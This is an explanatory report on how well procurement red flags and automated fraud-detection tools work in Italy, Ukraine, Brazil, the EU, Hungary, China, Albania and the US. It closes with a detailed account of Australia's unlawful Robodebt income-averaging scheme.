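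In the Italian data, these possible labels are barely correlated. The correlation between a police investigation and a conviction was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Investigations had almost no correlation with cost overruns (0.001) or delays (−0.013). A model trained to predict overruns would therefore probably flag quite different contracts from one trained to predict investigations.

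Many studies avoid the problem by predicting another red flag, usually a single bid, which is easy to compute in most countries. Gnaldi and Del Sarto object that this treats every tender with a single bid as certainly corrupt, which assumes what a validation study would need to establish. The models that Peppes and colleagues trained on tender documents have the same weakness.

Gnaldi and Del Sarto instead tested whether 15 red flags in Italian data were consistent with one another. They found several groups of flags that seem to measure different kinds of risk, so combining all the flags into one score calls for caution. Even consistent flags can all be wrong in the same case. After a flood, for example, a buyer may skip the public call, set a short deadline and receive one bid, all for the same innocent reason.

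Red flags are more useful for research than for investigating a single contract. According to *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption* (2022), they predict low competition and high prices, so researchers can use them to compare regions or periods across many contracts.

The offence a flag is meant to detect also matters. Villamil and Kertész compared tender exposure, their measure of possible cover bidding in the Philippines, with official cases against ten district offices. Tender exposure is the share of contested tenders in which a firm lost to a rival it loses to unusually often. It averaged 26% in the other offices where the method had found such pairs of firms.

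| Official action | Tender exposure of each office |
|---|---|
| Referral for bid rigging | 58%, 57%, 27% |
| Charges over kickbacks | 15%, 9%, 5% |
| Charges over conflicts of interest | 66%, 29%, 21%, 7% |

Two of the three offices referred for bid rigging were among the twelve most exposed in the country. All three offices with kickback cases were below average, but an official can take a cut of a contract without any firm submitting a fake bid. The measure may therefore be better than its overall record of five offices above average and five below suggests. Ten offices are too few to be sure, and some of the comparison offices may have escaped investigation so far.

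### Random audits as a better test

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using the national lottery's machinery to select municipalities for audits, so investigators did not choose which ones to examine. Each round selected about 50 to 60 municipalities, excluding those with more than 500,000 people (Muço 2025, *Measuring Corruption from Text Data*). Auditors then spent several days investigating how each one had used federal money. They carried out 2,194 inspections between 2003 and 2011.

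These audits give better labels because auditors visit municipalities chosen at random rather than on suspicion. A municipality gets a clean label only after auditors have looked and found nothing. The random sample also lets researchers estimate the base rate of corruption among all eligible municipalities and how much of it a tool fails to flag.

Researchers still have to decide what counts as corruption. Muço compares two teams that counted corrupt acts in the audit reports. One team found an average of 1.9 per municipality and the other found 3.8, although the second was trying to follow the first team's approach (the two samples were not identical). In later reports, the auditors' own count of severe irregularities averaged 25. The auditors judged severity mainly by possible financial loss, while the academics looked at how criminal an act was.

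Muço wrote a program that scores each report by its length, the number of images and irregularities it contains, and its use of terms such as "ghost firm". Where the two academic teams agreed closely, the score explained more than 70% of the variation in their counts, after allowing for differences between states. It explained only 31% of the variation in the auditors' count. The program measures only what auditors have already found. Predicting those findings from general facts about a municipality seems difficult, because features that earlier research had linked to corruption, such as economic development and remoteness, explained 17% of the variation in the score.

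Audits can still miss a well-hidden bribe, and random audits are an expensive way to find rare cases. In the imaginary example of 10,000 contracts, the tool left 8,860 unflagged, of which 40 were corrupt. An auditor who examined 250 of these unflagged contracts at random would expect to find about one corrupt contract. A practical compromise is to audit a random sample of the unflagged contracts and a much larger share of the flagged ones, then weight the results, as Babarytskyi and colleagues did. The estimate of missed cases will be rough, but it can't be made without auditing some unflagged contracts.

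### Do officials avoid known flags?

Even a flag that has passed a good test may stop working once officials know about it. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio argue that this has happened in Italy. They conclude that the most obvious and closely watched red flags are either unrelated to corruption or negatively associated with it. For example, when officials cited urgency to use special procedures, the contract was slightly less likely to go to an investigated firm. They suggest that corrupt officials expect scrutiny and choose other methods.

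The evidence for this is thin. The negative association with urgency was not statistically significant, and officials had invoked urgency in only 2% of the contracts. A rule change could also explain the association. During the same period, Italy raised from €200,000 to €1 million the contract value below which officials could negotiate directly with firms without claiming urgency, so they had less need to claim it. Experts in the field also told the researchers that investigators did not specifically target any of the indicators.

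Some flags that the authority could easily monitor did predict which firms were investigated. One was the use of quality scores as well as price to choose the winner, which gives officials more room to favour a bidder. In the smaller set of contracts, another was a bidding period shorter than the law allows.

The Philippine data contain a clearer example of officials adapting to a known limit. In late 2022 the public works department raised the limit on projects that district offices could handle themselves to 150 million pesos. Before then, no more than 20 contested contracts a year had budgets at that amount or up to 5% below it. There were 91 in 2023 and 408 in 2024. These officials were responding to an approval limit, not a red flag, and some may have wanted to keep projects local. But if officials can adjust budgets this quickly to stay within a limit, they can probably also adjust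 them to avoid a published flag.

Avoidance can still do some good. If officials stop setting short deadlines because they know software will flag them, honest firms get more time to bid, whatever the officials' motives. The flag may then stop predicting corruption because it has removed a bad practice, so a weak correlation is not enough reason to drop the flag.

How much this helps depends on what corrupt officials do instead. If they give firms plenty of time to bid but write a specification that only one company can meet, honest firms gain nothing. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio point out that switching methods can have drawbacks for a corrupt official. Quality scores are such a convenient way to steer a contract that an official may keep using them despite the risk of being caught. An official who switches to choosing by price alone will find it harder to favour a particular firm.

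One proposal is to limit access to information about which features the authorities monitor. Secrecy makes most sense for clues that are harmless in themselves and easy to disguise, such as odd spacing between bids. It makes less sense for practices that are harmful whatever the motive, such as very short deadlines, because buyers can correct them only if they know the rule. If a published flag then becomes rare, random audits can help show whether corruption has also fallen or just taken another form.

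## What do governments do with procurement flags?

A procurement flag has no effect until someone with the power to act looks into the contract. The systems now in use differ in who sees the flag, what it triggers, who checks it, and what results the authorities record.

### Ukraine's risk indicators

Ukraine's Prozorro platform has a risk module that continuously checks purchases against a list of official indicators. Flagged purchases appear in the online accounts of the State Audit Service, and the public can see them on a separate portal.

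A flag can lead the auditors to open what Ukrainian law calls monitoring, a check of up to 15 working days on whether the buyer followed procurement law. They can also open one after a tip from a public body or a civil society group (Kuts 2023, *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring*). If they find a violation, the buyer can avoid a fine by correcting it. The tender continues during the check, so auditors can't hold up a purchase merely by opening one. But the buyer may sign the contract before the auditors finish, and it is then too late to correct some violations.

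Ukraine's auditors decide which purchases to consider first largely by the number of flags, under rules set out in the finance ministry's order *Порядок застосування автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024). Purchases with four or more flags, at least one of them high-priority, go to the front of the queue. Those with a single high-priority flag come fourth, and those with several flags of only medium or low priority come fifth. The order gives no place in the queue to a purchase with just one medium- or low-priority flag. The head of the audit office, or someone acting for the head, decides whether to open a check. If the list is longer than the office's budget allows, that person can favour the most valuable purchases.

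This is a reasonable way to ration auditors' time, but it can put an honest emergency purchase ahead of a carefully hidden scheme.

The order also requires the auditors to report incorrectly triggered indicators in writing to Prozorro's administrator, who corrects the formula and writes back. But it does not require anyone to publish how often this happens. The procedure also seems to cover only faulty calculations, so an indicator that correctly counts three amendments on an honest contract would probably not qualify as an error.

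Tátrai and Németh point out in *IT Support of Public Procurement Red Flag Tools* that indicators need regular upkeep. Ukraine's fell badly out of date during the war. In August 2022 the economy ministry and the state company that runs Prozorro told the auditors that any review of the indicators should wait until martial law had ended. Two months later the government introduced a new form of open tender, which became the main competitive procedure, but the indicators did not cover it. By July 2023 the company wanted an urgent revision, with fewer indicators, limited to serious violations. The finance ministry approved 13 new indicators in September 2024.

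The share of auditors' new checks prompted by the new flags then rose from 1.25% in October 2024 to 61.35% in December, and fell to 20.88% in April 2025, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public Procurement Without the Hype*. These figures do not show whether the share fell because auditors lost confidence in the flags or just because they had more tips to follow up.

Governments cannot follow up everything. Ukraine's auditors can monitor only about one public purchase in 280. Public bodies there sign about 3 million contracts a year, and the auditors can monitor 10,500 to 11,000 purchases, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Тендерів між пов'язаними компаніями за рік стало в рази більше* (2026).

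Two indicators added in late 2025 produced 4,195 flags in their first two weeks, according to StateWatch, the Ukrainian think tank that helped introduce them. One marks contracts with three or more amendments, and the other marks contracts where the parties justified at least two amendments as improving the quality of what the buyer was getting. The total equals almost 40% of the checks that the auditors can carry out in a year, although some contracts triggered both indicators and many of the flags may have come from a backlog of older contracts.

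Some of these flags are also of limited use. StateWatch examined 26 contracts for army fuel and food, worth 23.36 billion hryvnias (about $520 million), and found that every one had at least two "quality" amendments. But most of the amendments changed bank details, tax codes or other administrative information. The flag correctly detected misuse of a legal clause, but an auditor looking for inflated prices would learn little from it.

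Auditors also tend to start checks late. Transparency International Ukraine estimates that they open 81.8% of checks only after the buyer has signed and published the contract. Oleksiy Aleksandrov, who heads monitoring at the audit service, told Закон і Бізнес that it is best to find violations before signing, because ending a contract can be difficult once work has begun.

### What Ukraine records

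The audit service records how many of its checks find violations, and most do. In a recent year it monitored 12,191 tenders and found violations in about 8,000 of them, according to the Kyiv Independent. Transparency International Ukraine's *Auditors Verify Fewer Than 2% of Tenders in Prozorro* summarises an earlier study, covering September 2018 to December 2019, in which 92% of checks found violations.

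Neither number measures the precision of the flags, because auditors also open checks on other grounds and a violation can be as minor as publishing a document late. Ivan Lakhtionov of Transparency International Ukraine says in *Auditors Assign Too Few Inspections* that auditors pick tenders in advance for official monitoring, so the 92% does not show how common violations are in general. To show how good the flags are, the service would have to publish separate results for checks that began with a flag and say how serious the violations were.

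Finding a violation does not always lead to a remedy. In the 2018–2019 study, buyers ignored the auditors' demands or met only some of them in 61% of cases. Fines are small and fall on individual officials. In 2025 courts heard 277 cases against officials for failing to reject a bid they should have rejected, and imposed 116 fines totalling 3.1 million hryvnias, an average of about 27,000 hryvnias ($600) each. By comparison, Закон і Бізнес reports that in the first nine months of 2026, firms with links to a rival bidder won 187 purchases worth an average of 2.4 million hryvnias each.

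People outside government also do some of this work. Dozorro, a project of Transparency International Ukraine, runs a monitoring portal and a network of civil society groups that look for suspicious tenders and report them to the authorities. An undated presentation by Transparency International Ukraine lists more than 35,000 appeals to oversight bodies, 3,700 "wins" and 48 criminal proceedings. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but the others may also have been justified, since the authorities may have lacked the time or the will to act. The organisation's *Annual report 2025* (2026) credits its procurement work with 14 criminal proceedings and budget savings of 1.1 billion hryvnias in 2025.

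### Brazil, the EU and Hungary

Brazil's Alice lets auditors intervene earlier. The program scans tender notices soon after federal buyers publish them and emails auditors about suspicious ones. It is used by the Comptroller General, which oversees the federal executive, and the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits it from outside. An auditor who finds an alert convincing can question the buyer while firms are still preparing bids, when it is much easier to correct a specification or cancel the tender. The best-known result is the €1.5 billion in suspended or cancelled tenders. But a suspended tender may have contained a drafting mistake rather than corruption, and the figure leaves out the alerts that auditors dismissed.

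The European Commission offers member states a free tool called Arachne for the officials who manage EU funds. It combines their data on projects and contracts with commercial databases on companies and their owners, and calculates risk scores. Under the Commission's guidance, a high score is a reason for a closer check, not proof of fraud. The scores are confidential, so outsiders cannot see what officials do with them. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors concluded in *Tackling fraud in EU cohesion spending* that the authorities managing these funds made too little use of data analytics.

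Hungary's Red Flags tool was partly inspired by Arachne, but anyone can use it. Transparency International Hungary and two partners built it with a Commission grant, at a cost of about €130,000, and launched it in 2015. Its red flags mark risks in the tender itself, such as fewer than three bids. It also has "pink flags" for background risks, such as a contract for road construction, a sector where Hungary's competition authority has found cartels.

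The tool had 700 to 800 registered users and about 20 visitors a day, according to the European Commission's 2021 account, *Early Warning Red Flags*. Its operators check serious cases, sometimes ask the buyer for more information, and publish what they find. They detected several cases of fraud, which the media reported, but none led to an official investigation. The government did not support the tool's development or change its procurement procedures in response, and no agency officially used the results.

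The tool costs only about €1,000 a year to maintain, so lack of money can hardly explain this. Part of the reason may be that the flags come mostly from notices for large contracts, and the operators had little or no access to tax or company registers. Prosecutors would still have had to find most of the evidence themselves.

### China's reviews of old tenders

In China, flags can go straight to people with the power to investigate. At least four provincial-level governments are using AI to re-examine old construction tenders. In September 2026 Anhui ordered a review of every construction project since 2021, by both software and staff. 吕 reports that a Shanghai platform has re-examined data from 12,000 past projects since its trial began in May.

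In the Jiangshan lighting case, an odd evaluation score led investigators to a bribe, and they then used the system to recheck other projects involving the same people. According to ifeng's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), they found that one of the officials, Feng Jiang, had also written the specification for a 2020 project to suit a particular firm and taken more than 200,000 yuan. In November 2025, a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison for bribery.

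A simpler rule caught a case in Wugang, in Hunan province, where building work worth more than 4 million yuan requires an open tender. A program that looks for projects split to stay under that threshold flagged two side-road contracts, worth about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan, with the same buyer, location, funding and type of work. The authorities opened an investigation into three people at the state-owned company that had commissioned the work, including its chair and general manager.

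The best-known figures are from Hefei, Anhui's capital, where more than 200,000 bid documents were screened and 324 collusion cases were solved. The ratio of these two numbers means little, because a single case can involve many documents and the police may have already known about some of the cases. Judging the model would require knowing how many documents it flagged and how many of those flags the police rejected.

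Neither article gives a count of false alarms. Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, told ifeng that officials should not accept a warning of collusion unless the system can show the grounds for it, such as odd prices or shared ownership. Wang also noticed that some buyers now hesitate even to hold normal meetings with firms. That may reduce favouritism, but it may also leave buyers knowing less about what the market can supply.

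### Does anyone report false flags?

| System | Who sees the flag | What it can trigger | Who checks it | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's indicators | Auditors and the public | A check on the buyer | State Audit Service | Checks, violations and fines |
| Alice | Federal auditors | Questions to the buyer, sometimes a suspended tender | Federal auditors | Value of tenders stopped |
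| Arachne | Officials managing EU funds | A closer check of a project | The same officials | Individual scores stay confidential |
| Hungarian Red Flags | Anyone | A query to the buyer or a news story | The tool's operators | Cases in the media, no investigations |
| China's reviews | Regulators and anti-corruption investigators | An official investigation | Investigators | Documents screened and cases solved |

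None of the results reported for these systems include the number of false flags. Ukraine comes closest, since its auditors must report faulty indicators to the administrator. Authorities prefer to publish successes, but they may also find false flags hard to count, because an auditor who finds nothing wrong cannot be sure that the contract is clean, and most flags are never checked.

Some agencies announce suspected fraud before anyone has confirmed it. The US General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, recently said it had identified $13 billion in suspected procurement fraud, and another $1.2 billion in five contracts related to COVID-19. Will (2026), in *GSA seeks tech to combat government contracting fraud*, reports that the agency is now asking companies for tools to find more. The agency says human judgment guides every decision. If so,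 it should eventually be able to report how much of the $13 billion was actually fraud.

### A system that some governments switched off

An earlier Chinese system suggests that officials may reject a tool because it works. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2019 that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Communist Party bodies had developed a system called Zero Trust. It compared more than 150 government databases to find, for example, unusual property transfers or irregularities in construction and land deals. Since 2012 it had helped catch 8,721 officials. Most kept their jobs after a warning or other light punishment.

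The system had run in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. Some local governments had since switched it off, including those of Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county in Hunan province. One researcher suggested that local governments might not feel comfortable with the new technology, but that does not prove they were protecting corrupt officials. According to the same report, the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which is a serious problem for an investigator who has to build a case. The report relies heavily on people who worked on the system and had reason to think well of it.

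Chinese authorities are more supportive of such tools in 2026. The party's central anti-corruption body publicised the Jiangshan case in January, and in February eight central government bodies issued guidance on wider use of AI in tendering. A local official may find it harder to switch off a tool that the central government is promoting. However, the published cases do not show whether investigators would pursue an equally odd score if it pointed to one of their superiors.

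### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to the cabinet. Until then Diella had been a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella was to oversee all public procurement contracts and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

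More than a year later, Diella is still not doing the job. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to introduce AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reproduces a November speech in which Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. He said Diella was "being prepared" to help with every stage, from technical specifications to bid evaluation, and to collect firms' paperwork from more than 40 public registers. At the same presentation he stressed that humans would still make the decisions. He also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

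Diella therefore has no record of procurement flags to assess. It is also unclear who would answer for any flags it produced. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that under Albania's constitution only a physical person can be a minister, because a minister must be accountable to citizens. DW also noted that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

Prosecutors are investigating corruption at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against the agency's tenders. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to IntelliNews'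 *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

The people who run fraud-detection software can still take bribes. If the allegations are true, the same officials could have chosen which tenders Diella examined or who received its warnings. A low share of single-bidder contracts can also give false reassurance, because cover bids can keep it low. In his November speech, Prime Minister Rama pointed out that only 23% of Albanian contracts had one bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU.

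### The Veterans Affairs script

In Hungary, officials did not act on warnings that humans had checked. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had the opposite problem in 2025, when officials used the output of an unreliable program. The program was meant to find contracts the department could do without, not to detect fraud.

In June 2025, Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky reported in ProPublica on a script that used a language model to identify "munchable" contracts, meaning ones that could be cancelled. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote the script. It used only about the first 10,000 characters of each document. It also used the model to extract each contract's value, but the model's figures were often made up. About 1,100 contracts were listed at $34 million each, although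 some were worth only around $35,000.

The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts first. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output.

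Some of these faults are easy to fix. Current models can read a whole contract, and the value should come from the department's own payment records. The question was a harder problem, because whether a hospital needs an outside company to maintain a machine depends on what its own staff can do, and the contract may not contain that information.

The script also shows that officials can act on flags even when they are unreliable. The administration wanted to cancel contracts quickly, and the script gave it a list of contracts to consider.

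### Why do flags go unused?

In Ukraine, the clearest reason is a shortage of staff. The auditors could examine only a tiny fraction of 3 million contracts, whatever order they took them in. Poor indicators make this worse because auditors spend time checking contracts where only the bank details changed instead of more suspicious ones. Fewer but better indicators, as Prozorro's operator proposed in 2023, would help with both problems. Transparency International Ukraine's *Public Procurement 2025* still calls for monitoring that is more preventive and based on risk.

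In Hungary, political resistance is a more plausible explanation, though the evidence is indirect. GI ACE's *Curbing corruption in procurement using 'red flags' risk indicators*, a summary of research on many countries, finds that ruling parties can more easily steer contracts to their allies where politicians have captured the bodies that run and monitor procurement. A better algorithm would achieve little in such places, because the people who receive the flags may also benefit from the contracts. The research also found that oversight by aid donors reduced some corruption risks, especially in countries with weak state capacity.

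These explanations would leave different traces in the records. If staff shortages are the main cause, the records should show many unopened flags, whoever the supplier is. If the flags are weak, the records should show that auditors opened them and found nothing. If powerful people are interfering, flags on politically connected firms should go unopened more often than equally serious flags on other firms.

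An audit office could collect the evidence with little extra work by recording a short reason whenever it closes a flag or decides not to open one. "No capacity", "innocent explanation found" and "instructed not to proceed" would be enough to start with. Few officials would choose the last option, so an outside auditor would also need to review a random sample of the unopened flags. The office would also learn how many of the flags it had checked were false.

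## What went wrong in Robodebt?

Between 2015 and 2019, Robodebt raised debts against about 433,000 Australians without a proper legal basis. The fault lay in how the scheme measured income. Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that from July 2010 the benefit rules applied the income test to each fortnight separately, so someone with irregular work could qualify for a full payment in one fortnight and a smaller one, or none, in the next. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, but the tax office had only a total for each job, usually covering a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

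### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. In this simplified version of the rules, the first A$100 of income in a fortnight has no effect, and every dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. The person correctly reports no earnings while on benefits and receives the full payment.

The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into a debt:

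averaged income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 50% × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

Both records are accurate, and the person owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone on benefits all year who earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$50 every second fortnight, but their averaged income of A$100 produces no reduction. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and few benefit recipients have them. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year. Averaging penalised people for taking part-time and casual work, although Whiteford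 points out that governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take it.

Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, was in almost the same position as the person in the example. She had worked full time for half the financial year and then claimed a student payment when she stopped to study. She told the Royal Commission that it was "really obvious" that someone had averaged her income over the whole year.

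### From employer checks to old payslips

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had already been comparing tax and benefit records since 2004, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by Australia's acting Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). The department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. Staff could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. In the example above, the older process could have produced the same flag, but an officer could have asked the employer when the person had worked and then closed the case.

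Under Robodebt, the department dropped the employer checks. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before. It sent people automatic letters about the discrepancy and asked them to confirm or update their income online. If they did not reply or left gaps, the system filled in the averages and issued a debt notice, often adding a 10% recovery fee. The department could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, or pass the debt to private collectors.

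Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove their alleged debts. This sometimes required payslips from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office asked people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had closed. Others refused to help, and recipients had no power to make them hand over records.

The letters made this harder because, until January 2017, they left out the number of the department's compliance helpline and did not clearly explain that using the tax office's figure could increase a debt. They also asked people to "confirm" their income, which was misleading because the annual figure was often correct. A casual security guard, whom Glenn calls Mr S, confirmed the figure because it was correct and got a debt of A$3,777.43. He told the Ombudsman's office that his former employer had gone out of business and that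 Centrelink would not accept bank statements instead of payslips. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

Another complainant, Ms D, had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings on the website. The system calculated a debt of A$2,203.24, which staff reduced to A$332.21 after reading her payslips. Ms B was overseas when Centrelink sent her letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years.

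Moynihan's *Robodebt* criticises the scheme for treating silence as agreement that a debt was correct. This practice also made it impossible to judge the scheme's accuracy from its own results. About 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, which critics called the error rate. Glenn rejected that label and noted that the figure had been similar under the manual process. The two figures are not comparable, however, because the other 80% under Robodebt included people who had never seen the letter or could not find their payslips. The true share who owed nothing could have been much higher.

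### The warnings

The Department of Human Services developed the idea in 2014, but the separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that Social Services staff doubted the idea was lawful. On 7 November 2014, a policy official wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone would defend such debts in a tribunal or court. In December, a departmental lawyer advised more cautiously that the debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

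An officer at Human Services had reached a different view in October, concluding that one section of the law did allow averaging, although current policy was to assess income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015 the department's own lawyers answered three questions about the proposal, but nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful.

Human Services had also tested averaging on old records, and it produced an overpayment in 94% of the 2010–11 cases. The test couldn't establish how many of these people had really been overpaid, because averaging could itself create false debts. According to another internal document, averaging increased debts by 13.06%. Yet when the Ombudsman's office asked in 2017 whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, the department said it had not.

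In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law, but by early March the proposal being prepared for Cabinet said that it would not. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct but that two officials had, one by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

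People began to challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn a department's decision. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the method nor appealed, so no court had to decide whether the method was lawful. People who won had their debts corrected, but the department kept sending notices to others. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book *Money, Power, and AI*, repeats the charge that the government "gamed" this form of review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended publishing important first-instance rulings on benefits, which would let other claimants use them.

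The Ombudsman's inquiry did not stop the scheme either. It concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. But the department had chosen to stop collecting the information that would have shown when people earned their money, so this conclusion avoided the main problem. The Ombudsman's office had also been misled about the earlier legal advice. Most of its recommendations concerned clearer letters, a better website and more help for vulnerable people. Clearer letters could help some people avoid an averaged debt, but they did not make averaging lawful. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on carrying out the recommendations.

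### The courts and the Royal Commission

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. On 27 November the government settled Amato's case by agreeing to Federal Court declarations that her debt was invalid. In 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid on debts calculated by averaging and cancel what remained unpaid.

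The main figures for the scheme come from a class action that began eight days before the Amato declarations. The table also includes the compensation that followed.

| | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | About 433,000 | At least A$1.763 billion |
| Money collected on those debts | About 381,000 | About A$751 million |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | About 394,000 compensated | A$112 million, including legal costs |
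| Settlement approved in 2026 | About 125,000 registered | Up to A$548.5 million, including costs |

The first row counts debts that the government had no valid basis for claiming, though some of the people who received notices did owe money. Some had been overpaid by less than the notice said, and payslips might have shown that others owed the full amount. The government argued in court that several of the people leading the class action owed it money. The share of debts that were false is unknown because the government raised them without collecting the evidence.

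Refunds were separate, so the 2021 settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. It paid nothing to about 254,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action. For about 202,000 of them, the department had worked out the debt largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, and it had collected no money from the rest of this group. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful.

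The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, made public many thousands of documents, including many that the class action's lawyers had never seen. It found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The final report concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (extracted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, barnoldlaw, 2023).

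The new documents supported a more serious legal claim, misfeasance in public office, which applies when officials know that they are acting unlawfully and will probably cause harm, or are reckless about both. In September 2024 two members of the class action sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement on this basis. The two sides reached a new agreement in 2025, and the attorney-general, Rowland, announced A$475 million in compensation in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Beach (2026) approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Beach thought the misfeasance claim was especially strong for the period after 2017, but no court had to decide it because of the settlement.

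People who registered can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who repaid money they did not owe, and A$1,000 for other eligible people who can show that the debt caused them loss. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, but it requires evidence. One person objected that requiring evidence was unfair to those who had been too poor at the time to see a doctor or keep records. Beach thought some proof was necessary to stop money going to unfounded claims.

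According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the law firm running the settlement expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, about 13 years after Robodebt began. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so about A$1 billion of it is money that the government claimed but never collected, which is not a cost in the usual sense. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

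### What the debts did to people

In 2021, 680 people filed objections to the first settlement. Many wrote that the scheme had caused them financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Some had thought about suicide. Moynihan reports that people took out loans or sold their cars to pay.

Ministers added to the shame by talking about overpayments and fraud together. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, warned on television that people would have to repay their debts and might end up in prison. The Royal Commission found that Tudge abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism.

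Several families have said that a relative died by suicide after receiving a debt notice, and two bereaved mothers were prominent in the court proceedings. Beach referred to many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement allows claims from people who were close to someone who died, if the debt materially contributed to the death and the claimant developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and claimants do not have to prove that the debt was the only one.

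These accounts are strong evidence that the scheme did serious harm, but they come from people who came forward, so they cannot show how common each kind of harm was.

### Was it the algorithm or the policy?

From July 2015, a year before the online system started, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Debts based only on averaging were just as invalid when a person calculated them, which is the best evidence that software did not make the scheme unlawful.

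*The Automated Welfare State* argues that the problem was a rush to digital services and failures of governance, design, ethics and legality, rather than automation itself. Earlier software had helped Centrelink avoid serious errors as it cut staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) noted that the information going into the debt calculation had changed, but the calculation had not. The calculator could produce the correct debt if it received the correct fortnightly earnings.

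Moynihan calls Robodebt a failure of automation, which he defines as using data to create digital defaults for decisions. Averaging was one such default, which applied whenever someone failed to respond. Automation also removed people who might have noticed problems. An officer who opened Amato's file could have seen that she had claimed for only half the year. According to Moynihan, compliance staff did raise concerns in early 2016, but managers dismissed them.

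Automation also helped make the policy attractive because it made cases cheaper to process. The department had a backlog of 866,857 matches from three financial years and estimated that it could recover A$1.2 billion from them. At the old rate of about 20,000 investigations a year, staff would have needed 43 years to clear the backlog.

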